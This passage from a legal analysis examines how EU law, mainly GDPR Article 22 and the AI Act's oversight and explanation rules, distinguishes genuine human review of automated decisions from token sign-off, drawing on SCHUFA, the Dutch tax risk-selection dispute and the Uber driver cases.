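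A benefits office can require a caseworker to approve each refusal letter before it goes out, or it can send the letter at five o'clock unless a caseworker stops it. The caseworker might read the same file in both cases, but if the caseworker is ill, the claimant loses the benefit only under the second arrangement.

Baum and Laux read Article 22's wording as naturally requiring a person to approve decisions, and Article 14's as requiring a person who can stop the system and is prepared to do so. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations and intervene to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A caseworker who must approve every refusal but does so without thinking is not an overseer under this definition. A supervisor who understands the tool and can stop it may be a better safeguard, even if they decide no individual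 claims.

Suppose the office's 500 flags arrive evenly over a year, and 120 of the 360 honest people flagged are seasonal workers. The caseworkers review every file and confirm every flag. After three months, a supervisor notices the pattern and has the supplier correct the tool. By then 30 seasonal workers have lost their benefit, but the correction lets the other 90 keep theirs.

However, the example, like much of the argument, compares a good supervisor with bad reviewers. The careful caseworker in the earlier comparison of override rates cleared 290 of the 360 honest claimants, far more than this supervisor. Baum and Laux also take Article 22 at its least demanding when they write that a perfunctory gate can satisfy it. The regulators' guidelines already treated a decision as solely automated if the human had no actual influence on it. Their argument does establish that putting a person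 in every decision guarantees very little, and that a regulator would be wrong to check only whether a person is present.

A more basic objection comes from individual rights. The 30 seasonal workers who lost their benefit before the supervisor acted are no better off because the tool now works for other people. Each of them has a right to be heard and a right to an effective remedy, so a good average result does not fulfil the office's duty to each claimant. Baum and Laux's own account of timing supports this objection. A person who reviews logs every week changes how the system will behave in future, and one who sets its limits beforehand changes the range of possible decisions, but only someone who can act before an output takes effect can change the decision in that case.

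A defender of supervision can reply that the inattentive caseworkers did not help those 30 people either. The office could also hold all refusals for a day so that a supervisor could withdraw some, which Baum and Laux would count as intervening in time. That would help a particular seasonal worker only if the supervisor opened her file or already knew that such flags were unreliable. Someone would still need to ask the claimant for her payslips if the outcome depended on them and only she had them. Supervision therefore works better alongside individual review than in place of it, except perhaps where the individual review would only be token.

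The Act does not separate the overseer from the decision-maker. Its provision on automation bias refers particularly to systems that advise people who decide, so the overseer may well be the caseworker. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who has to keep a process running may lack the distance to criticise it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, and designing systems to show when a reviewer's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. However, distance from individual decisions does not guarantee independence. In their example, an intensive-care doctor who has long worked with a warning system comes to perceive danger in the system's terms, even when overriding it. A benefits supervisor who knows claimants only through the tool's statistics could likewise come to see them in the tool's terms.

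### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the Act's most direct help for people affected by a decision. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. It applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of such a system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

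Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so a claimant can use the right to an explanation even if a caseworker examined her file with great care, much as people in France could from 1978. This partly closes the gap in the GDPR, under which an office can owe less explanation once it adds a genuine reviewer. Article 26 supports the right by requiring deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, including one that only assists with decisions, since people who don't know about a system won't ask for an explanation of it.

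It is uncertain how much an explanation under Article 86 must contain. "The system flagged your claim and a caseworker confirmed the flag" describes the system's role but gives the claimant nothing to dispute. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the information must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively, which implies that it must include the reasons for the decision. This reading fits the word "meaningful" and would require the caseworker to have had a reason for confirming the flag. Even then, Article 86 would entitle the claimant to hear the reasons but not to get a new decision.

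An opinion published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right in Article 86 may have limited effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The prediction is fair for solely automated decisions, which the GDPR already covers. But the GDPR right may not be available when a caseworker really took part in the decision, so Article 86 could add most in those cases.

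It is also unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The 2026 amendment postponed only three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed. A claimant could argue that the list in Annex III already identifies the systems clearly enough. The office would reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

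### Product safety and the word "effective"

Some of these difficulties come from the kind of law the AI Act is. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, contrasts the Act, a product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, with the GDPR, which directly protects fundamental rights. Product safety law works well for a lift, because an engineer can test it before anyone uses it and a small remaining risk is acceptable if the benefits are large enough. Punzi and colleagues cite the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who argue that features of this approach are hard to reconcile with preventing violations of rights. The same flag from the benefits office's tool can lead to a harmless letter in one office and an unlawful refusal in another, and nobody can certify in advance that the second office will respect its claimants' rights.

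There are good replies to this criticism. The Act regulates deployers as well as products, and it leaves the claimant's rights under other laws in place. Product rules can also reach problems that individual rights cannot. A claimant who wins an appeal gets her benefit back, but the supplier may go on selling a tool that predicts corrections and labels them "suspected fraud". A market surveillance authority, the kind of body that can order unsafe goods off the market, could make the supplier change the tool everywhere. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a system through that authority, and might find discrimination that cannot be seen in any single file. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to anyone who would treat compliance with Article 14 as a substitute for protecting a particular person.

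Another criticism is that the Act provides no measure of whether oversight is effective. Bauer argues that an overseer's ability to correct the system cannot be seen in the output, and that it declines when the system is good because the overseer seldom has to use it. A regulator can see that an office assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person would catch an error. Bauer proposes that a company selling human backup for an AI system promise to pay the client if the backup fails. A company that knew its reviewers were poor would not dare to promise much, so the contract might tell business clients how good the reviewers are. However, the payment would go to the client and not the person harmed by the error, and courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay far more than the loss.

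Bauer is right about what the Act makes visible but gives up on measurement too early. An office can test its reviewers with planted files, and an inspector could ask for the results. It is harder to decide what result is good enough. Baum and Laux point out that there is no agreed fact about what is "safe enough" and that effectiveness depends on the technology, the person and the organisation together. That is a reason not to write a single figure into a law that covers both exam marking and asylum. But the law could still require each deployer to measure its own reviewers and justify the result, which Article 14 does not expressly do.

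### Standards, guidance and the new dates

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Act, a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard on oversight could specify how to test whether users understand a warning, or merely require the provider to document that the warning exists. Engineers and company representatives will help make that choice, and much of what "effectively" means in practice will depend on it.

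The amendment's preamble cites delays in preparing the standards and setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the duties. The Commission expects the new timetable to ensure that standards and other support are in place before the rules apply, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Official guidance has not filled the gap either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with which systems are high-risk. datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they are non-binding and do not cover how to meet the requirements. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) have also been working on joint guidelines on how the Act and the GDPR fit together. In January 2026 the EDPB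 and EDPS expected them later that year, and in June IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. These joint guidelines would be the natural place to explain whether an overseer under Article 14 also counts as a human reviewer under Article 22. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but sets no deadline.

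The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, confirms the new dates. For stand-alone high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and policing, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. The proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR is in a separate bill.

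Many systems will have longer to comply, because the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. The cut-off depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a company could buy an unchanged 2026 hiring tool in 2029 and the rules still wouldn't apply. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so the benefits office would have to comply by then even if its tool never changed. Private employers have no such deadline. The rule spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful when they first sold them, but it also gives suppliers a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make oversight easier.

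### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the ECHR, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The treaty is much less specific than the AI Act. Article 8 requires states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It does not list what an overseer must be able to do or divide the work between providers and deployers. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and gives states more choice about how to address risks from other private companies.

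The convention is more helpful on remedies. Under its Article 14, people should receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system that can significantly affect human rights, and should be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects, and the convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. This comes closer than Article 14 of the AI Act to guaranteeing that a person will review a claimant's case.

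The convention is an agreement between states and puts no direct duty on the tool's supplier. A claimant cannot bring a complaint under it to the European Court of Human Rights, though she could still rely on the ECHR itself. But its phrase "substantially informed by" is a useful test for AI recommendations. It would cover a benefits office that refused a claim because of a flag, even if a caseworker made the final decision.

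## When a recommendation already counts as the decision, 2023 to 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so organisations that put a person at the end of the process have usually argued that the machine's output was only advice. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument for credit scores. It held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily enough. The ruling raised the question of whether earlier steps can also count as automated decisions, such as a tool's selection of the people whose cases an official will examine.

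### The SCHUFA judgment

The case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but refused to say which information it had used for hers or how it had weighted each item, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only informed lenders, who made their own decisions. Germany's highest civil court had accepted much the same defence in 2014. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

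The Court of Justice considered the three conditions in Article 22(1) in turn: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone, partly because a decision may include a "measure" under Recital 71. It readily found the second condition met, since no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.

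The third condition was the hardest to meet, because a score affects no one until a lender acts on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers whose scores were too low, so the Court concluded that the score itself significantly affected the consumer. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. This applies even if a human makes the final decision, as a Dutch minister explained to parliament in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025).

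The Court wanted to close the gap left by the 2014 ruling, under which the agency knew the formula but the bank made the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would never have to meet Article 22's conditions, and OQ would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which could not give one.

After the ruling, an agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores must qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). Germany had a statutory provision on scoring, but the Court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law and left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

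The SCHUFA judgment can cover automation bias as well as token review. Even on Bygrave's reading, the older rule did not cover a decision by a loan officer who studied each file but deferred too readily to the score. Under SCHUFA, the score is already fully automated when it reaches the officer, and whether the rule applies depends on how far the lender follows it.

### How much reliance is too much

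The Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. The case was in German, and under the German text the test is whether the contract depends *maßgeblich* on the score, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". A reader of the English version could therefore easily set the threshold too low. The ruling clearly covers a bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that refuses 60.

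Refusal rates are also weaker evidence of reliance on a score than they seem. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. Without the scores, the first bank's officers would have refused 90 of them on income and debts alone, while the second bank's officers would have refused only 40. The score added five refusals at the first bank and 55 at the second, so only the second depends heavily on it. To detect this difference, someone would have to give officers the same files with and without scores. A rejected applicant cannot run that experiment and seldom knows even the refusal rate, so much will depend on what national courts require the bank or the agency to prove.

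Another difficulty is that an agency's legal position depends on how much its customers rely on its scores. The same score can be an automated decision at one lender and ordinary information at another. The agency could require lenders by contract to consider other evidence, but if they ignored the clause, they would still rely on the score just as much.

The invented benefits office runs its own tool and makes its own refusals, so it cannot claim that another organisation holds the explanation, and that part of the Court's reasoning fits it less well than a credit agency. The broad meaning of "decision" still applies, as does the concern about avoiding Article 22 by splitting a process into steps. If caseworkers confirm nearly every flag without questioning it, calling the flag mere preparation does not help the office. If they read each file and clear most of the honest claimants, the flag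 still determines who is investigated but not who is refused.

### What an organisation must explain

When a score counts as a decision, the person scored has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The Court explained in February 2025 what that information must contain, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month (C-203/22).

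An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a woman called CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and in 2019 a federal court held that the agency had not explained it sufficiently. CK then tried to enforce that ruling, but the city of Vienna refused because it considered that the agency had already done enough. The information CK had received suggested that her creditworthiness was particularly good, which made the refusal of the contract harder to understand.

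The Court held that an organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation satisfies this duty. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result. If the benefits office refused claims automatically, it might tell a claimant that her declared income was €600 a month below the figure in her tax record, and that the tool would not have flagged a difference under €200. She could then check the tax record for a mistake.

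Such explanations are limited because several different changes to the data would usually have changed the result, and the organisation chooses which to mention. It might cite the income difference and leave out that the tool would also not have flagged her at a different address. The words "actually applied" help because a true statement about income would still not fully describe a procedure in which the address also mattered. They should also rule out plausible reasons that a language model writes afterwards without regard to how the system reached its result.

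The agency had argued that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, an organisation that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is much better than letting the company decide, because someone independent sees the formula, but it is slow. CK waited more than five years after the federal court's ruling for the Court of Justice to tell the Viennese judges how to proceed.

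The ruling substantially strengthens the reasons reading. But Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22. An applicant whose bank uses the score as one minor factor among many may get much less, so the disagreement about how much reliance on a score brings a decision under Article 22 also affects who receives an explanation.

### People sorted before anyone reviews them

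Two years before SCHUFA, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argued in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that Article 22 is hard to apply to processes with several stages, where some steps are automatic and others are not. An organisation may have plenty of human involvement overall while a particular group of people gets none.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. Software rejects 900, and a recruiter carefully reads the other 100 and hires five people. The decision to reject the 900 was solely automated, because nobody read their applications. The recruiter's careful reading of the other 100 does not change that, even though the recruiter chose everyone who was hired.

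The benefits office sorts people in the opposite direction. Its tool flags 500 claims for caseworkers to review and the office pays the other 9,500 automatically, so everyone who might lose a benefit has a human reviewer. But if two claimants have the same discrepancy and the tool flags only one of them, only that claimant has to explain it. The tool has therefore decided who risks refusal before a caseworker does anything.

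It is then unclear whether the decision is the score, the flag, the caseworker's conclusion or the letter. It is also unclear whose situation determines whether the effect is significant. If a possible refusal is enough, the tool significantly affects every claimant it assesses. If only an actual refusal counts, nobody can know whether Article 22 applied to the flag until the caseworker has finished, which is too late to design the system lawfully.

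Binns and Veale also point out that an earlier automated step can rule out some outcomes before a person is involved. For example, the office might automatically send some flags to a team that corrects errors and others to a fraud team that can only confirm or drop a suspicion. If a claimant with a late payslip is sent to the fraud team, even a conscientious caseworker could not treat the matter as a simple correction.

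They doubted that courts and regulators could find one clear, fair and consistent interpretation for all such systems. SCHUFA makes it easier to treat an early step as the decision, but its test depends on how the recipient of a score uses it when deciding about a contract. The judgment leaves open whether being chosen for investigation is itself a significant effect. That question became a dispute about how the Dutch state could lawfully check tax returns.

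### The Dutch dispute over risk selection

The Dutch tax authority processes most returns automatically and uses selection rules to choose which ones officials should check by hand. The benefits and customs services work similarly. A general exemption in Dutch law allows public bodies to make automated decisions, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling. If selecting a return is itself an automated decision based on profiling and has significant effects, a specific law must authorise it.

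In March 2024 the government sent parliament an opinion from the *landsadvocaat*, the state's lawyers. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Periodiek overleg geautomatiseerde besluitvorming* (2024), a briefing note for ministers, the lawyers thought that using profiling to select a return or application for manual checking was probably a decision that significantly affected the person. They also thought that human involvement after the selection made no difference. On that view, if the selection was a prohibited decision, even an excellent review by an official afterwards would not make it lawful.

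The government also asked the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which replied with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The regulator agreed with the lawyers that profiling is a broad concept. Selecting everyone above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that such people tend to make mistakes, but not if the reason is that a different tax rate applies above that amount, because the system is then only applying the law to a fact. A system that marks 1% of applicants as risky also profiles the other 99% by classing them as low-risk. The regulator even accepted that selecting someone is a "decision", since any choice by a system with consequences for an individual can be one.

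It disagreed about the effect. In its view, a light, ordinary check that people can expect does not normally affect them significantly, even if it takes up their time, and neither does a greater chance that someone will find an error in their return. A greater chance of serious consequences can be significant, as can effects that last a long time, recur or spread to another setting.

This led the regulator to place the human in an unusual position. Meaningful intervention comes after the automated decision to select someone and before that decision has any consequences for them. The selection can therefore be fully automated without breaking Article 22, as long as nothing significant happens until an official has considered whether it should. The regulator concluded that a public body needs no specific law for automated risk selection if it meets five conditions:

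- it has examined the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it;
- it checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway;
- selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention;
- selection does not automatically have other significant effects;
- the person can learn about the selection.

Under the third condition, the official must know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision, and must check whether the assumption behind the rule is true of the person selected. If a rule selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official has to find out whether this homeowner made one. An official who does not know how the rule works cannot intervene meaningfully, so the decision remains solely automated. The benefits office would fail this condition as long as its caseworkers believed that the tool predicted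 fraud, when it actually predicts corrections.

Other parts of the advice are stricter than its main conclusion. A public body needs a specific law if the computer in effect decides who gets an unannounced home visit, or if the body automatically stores risk labels or shares them for other uses. It must not use a selection rule at all if nobody can properly test the criteria, as may happen with the weights in a neural network, because the person affected could be unable to prove discrimination in court. The regulator drew this last point from the Court of Justice's passenger data judgment, extending the Court's concern about opaque systems from air travel to public administration in general.

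Repeated selection also matters. Suppose a rule selects seasonal workers for a check with a probability of 20% a year and everyone else with a probability of 4%. If selection is independent each year, the chance of at least one check in five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, for a seasonal worker, and 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, for anyone else. A single request for payslips is a small burden, but the rule places it on seasonal workers five times as often. The regulator thought that a structurally and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations could become significant once it was serious enough, but did not give a figure.

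### The returns that nobody selects

The regulator's conclusion about unselected returns depended on treating selection and assessment as separate steps. When the tax authority does not select a return, a computer issues the assessment without human involvement. This is plainly an automated decision with legal effects, and profiling helped determine that nobody would check it. But the regulator reasoned that profiling had not influenced the amount due, which came from facts supplied in the return and by banks and employers. The assessment was therefore not "based on" profiling, and the general Dutch exemption could cover it.

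That exemption left each public body to provide its own safeguards, whereas Article 22 requires the law itself to protect people from that body. The regulator considered this part of the Dutch statute invalid but thought that general administrative law could often supply the safeguards, including reasons and a way to contest the assessment. It also expected automation to protect citizens as well as the treasury, by detecting signs that people have made mistakes to their own disadvantage, such as forgetting a deduction.

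The regulator's opinion is more convincing on ordinary checks. Tax authorities have to choose which returns to examine, and a letter asking for a receipt is hard to compare with refusing a loan. The state's lawyers are more convincing on intrusive investigations, as the regulator largely concedes. Their approach is also easier for a court to apply, because the court would not need to find out what happened in thousands of later reviews. Under the regulator's approach, the same selection is lawful if officials really examine the cases and may be unlawful if they do not.

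### A lawyer's criticism and the government's reply

Fatma Çapkurt criticised the regulator's advice in the legal journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* in April 2025. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), a record of parliamentary questions and the government's answers, describes two of her objections. She argued that the five conditions are hard to derive from Article 22 because they do not determine whether a decision is based solely on profiling. She also argued that the regulator had overlooked the right to private life, which public bodies may restrict only on the basis of legislation.

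The government accepted that the conditions did not entirely match Article 22 and explained that the regulator had meant them for selections outside the article's prohibition. This is a fair answer for the conditions on discrimination and notice, which can rest on other parts of the law. It is weaker for the third condition, meaningful intervention, because that intervention is what is supposed to take the selection outside Article 22.

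The government agreed that any interference with private life needs a clear, foreseeable and accessible law. It pointed out that the GDPR already requires public bodies to have a legal duty or public task as a basis for using personal data. But a statute that requires an authority to collect taxes may not mention profiling taxpayers. The SyRI judgment shows why Çapkurt's objection matters. The Hague court struck down that system under the right to private life without deciding whether its risk reports were automated decisions, so a public body could satisfy the regulator's reading of Article 22 and still lose a case under Article 8 of the ECHR.

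The member of parliament who asked the questions also saw a conflict with SCHUFA, since the regulator did not require a specific law. The government replied that SCHUFA concerns cases in which the outcome mainly depends on the score, whereas here consequences follow only after a real review. If that is true, the two positions are compatible. The government said that, as far as it knew, this was how it worked in practice, but that nobody had yet definitively settled what makes human intervention meaningful. It declined to list possibly unlawful algorithms across central government because the regulator's advice had changed how it saw that request.

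### When the tax authority had to show its review

The regulator did not investigate actual practice for its 2024 advice. But in April 2024 it began a five-year programme to supervise the tax authority, and in March 2025 it asked for information about the authority's selection tools. It gave its conclusions in a letter of 8 August, five weeks after the government reassured parliament.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), the regulator could not establish from the available information whether the tax authority complied with Article 22. It doubted that the authority could show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful. There was no structural, periodic check for discrimination. Meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or the authority could not yet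 prove that it did. The regulator urged the authority to produce a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its tools against the law and recording the results, and the authority agreed.

Officials may have examined returns thoroughly without recording it, so these findings do not establish that they were confirming selections blindly. But the legality of the selections depended on that examination, so the missing evidence was a serious problem in itself. A taxpayer could hardly prove what an official had considered, and the authority could not prove it either. The regulator had meanwhile started work on practical guidance about meaningful intervention.

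The episode also tests the argument against a specific law on risk selection. The regulator's interpretation gave public bodies considerable freedom in return for real review, and one of the country's largest users of such tools could not show that it had carried out that review. A statute could have required the authority to record officials' reasons and publish the results of discrimination checks before using the tools, though it would not have made officials examine returns more carefully. Parliament could also have debated which groups the tools were likely to affect.

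### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, while the Dutch authorities were working out what Article 22 required, the European Commission proposed to change it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would replace the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that such a decision "may" be made "only where" it meets one of three conditions, which correspond to the existing exceptions.

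EDRi objected that this turns a prohibition into a permission. Logically the difference is small, since a decision that met none of the three conditions would still be unlawful. The new wording would also remove any doubt about whether people have to invoke the rule. But judges usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might read conditions on a permission more broadly. The new sentence also omits the words "right not to be subject", which express what the person is owed.

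The change to the contract exception would have more immediate effects. Currently, an organisation can make an automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract, which is hard to argue if staff could reasonably handle the applications. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary "regardless of whether" a person could have made it. A landlord who could read all 20 applications in an afternoon could instead let software reject applicants and argue that choosing a tenant is necessary for the lease.

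The Commission's preamble adds that where several equally effective automated methods exist, the organisation should use the least intrusive. This compares automated methods only with each other, not with human assessment. EDRi warned in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that automated decisions could become easier to justify in high-stakes cases, such as applications for housing or credit.

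Supporters of the change can reply that the current test is uncertain and rather artificial. A person could in principle make almost any decision, so under a strict reading the exception would almost never apply. The applicant would also keep the right to a review after the decision. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a quick online loan, but less so for jobs and housing, where the employer or landlord may have chosen someone else before a person reconsiders the rejected application.

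The proposal could also affect credit agencies. The exception refers to a contract between the person and "a" data controller, and does not expressly say that the controller making the automated decision must be a party to it. An agency could therefore argue that its score is necessary for the borrower's contract with the bank. If courts accepted this, the agency could accept that its score is an automated decision under SCHUFA and justify it more easily than before. It would still have to give the explanation required by the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The benefits office would gain little, because claimants have no contract with it.

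### What happened to the proposal in 2026

Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position of 22 June, again contains an amendment to Article 22, although EDRi had read an early Council draft as showing that the governments had dropped the change. The new text appears to restore the words "right not to be subject" but keeps, at least in the preamble, the clarification that the possibility of a human decision does not rule out an automated one. That would meet EDRi's objection to the form of the rule but leave the wider contract exception largely in place.

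A blocking minority of governments led by Germany and Poland stopped that draft at the end of June. According to EDRi, some governments wanted more deregulation. The member states' ambassadors discussed a new compromise on 7 October without agreeing, then settled the Council's position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). White's summary of the agreed 179-page text covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention automated decisions.

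Parliament has not adopted a position. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the joint draft report that its civil liberties and industry committees published on 25 June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Tar (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that the lawmakers presented the joint draft on 13 July and planned to negotiate amendments after the summer. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments by late October, Rijo notes. For now, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

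## How courts and regulators tell real review from a signature, 2023 to 2026

Courts and regulators will still have to find out whether a person really took part in a decision, however the EU rewrites Article 22. Usually they have only the organisation's description of its review and whatever records it kept. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide from such evidence whether Uber's staff had investigated the suspected fraud its software flagged or had merely signed off on the software's findings.

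### Uber's risk team

Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud, which ended their contracts and cut off an important source of income. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's defence that software first searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information.

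On paper this is a good process. It resembles the regulators' 2018 example of a reviewer who takes account of other factors, and it adds a second person. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. But the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team's work, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven, according to Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021). They also thought the case was clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions.

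The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. Biber lists several facts the court considered. Uber's own privacy statement said that the company made automated decisions when it deactivated users "identified as having engaged in fraud". Its messages to the drivers were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. The risk team worked in Kraków, Poland. Uber did not explain how the team had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

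The strongest evidence against Uber is the lack of examples. If its staff had often rejected the software's suspicions after investigating, Uber was the party best placed to show it. The general messages are weaker evidence. A reviewer who had confirmed a particular fraud could normally have named it, but a company may also keep such messages vague to avoid revealing how it detects fraud. The team's location proves little, since someone in Kraków can study trip records as well as someone in London.

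Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is fairly reliable evidence because the driver can deny that it took place. It can also bring out facts missing from the data. For example, the software might flag a driver for repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, and only the driver may know that the car kept breaking down. But an interviewer may have already made the decision, and a reviewer who studies the trip records without calling the driver may still change the outcome. The court's approach favours review that leaves evidence, which is reasonable in a lawsuit, but such review is not necessarily good.

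Both courts asked whether people had intervened meaningfully, so they differed mainly on proof. The first accepted an unchallenged description of the procedure. On appeal the drivers challenged it, so Uber needed evidence of what its staff had done in their cases. A written protocol alone therefore gives an organisation weak protection in court.

### The driver who lost the explanation too

Because of the interview, the fourth driver also did not get an explanation of the software. The appeal court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision applies only to solely automated decisions. The three drivers who had faced token review were entitled to this information, but the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused it to the fourth.

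Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The court accepted that the Dutch text could also cover partly automated decisions but relied on the English and French versions, which Metikoš considers just as open to the wider reading. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for such information although the decision was not solely automated. The fourth driver did receive a message describing the conduct that Uber objected to, but Uber sent it voluntarily.

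For the other three, the court required Uber to provide information about the factors it had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court found Uber's refusal disproportionate to the harm of unexplained dismissals and discipline. Metikoš notes that Uber could have protected its secrets by giving partial information. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

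In a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the argument was mostly about how seriously an automated process affected drivers. In 2021 the district court had found a significant effect only in Ola's automatic fines for rides that its system classified as invalid. According to Biber, the appeal rulings also treated ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores on the two platforms as automated decisions.

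### The €825 million fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for not informing them sufficiently. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the human rights league LDH submitted to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

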